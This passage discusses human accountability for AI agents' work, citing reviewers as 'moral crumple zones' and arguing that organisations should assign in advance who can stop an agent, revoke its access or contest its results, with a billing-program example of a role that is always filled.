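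People can also remain responsible for work they don't fully understand. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* accepted code without understanding all of it and relied on the tests. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. They argue that organisations should decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest its results. Those people also need the training and paid time to do this.

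The maintainer who approved the rounding rule may have left the company by the time a customer disputes an invoice. The company should therefore assign responsibility for the billing program to a role that is always filled, and give whoever holds it access to the contracts and the authority to correct past invoices. If the company never gave the maintainer the contracts, it shares responsibility for the mistake.
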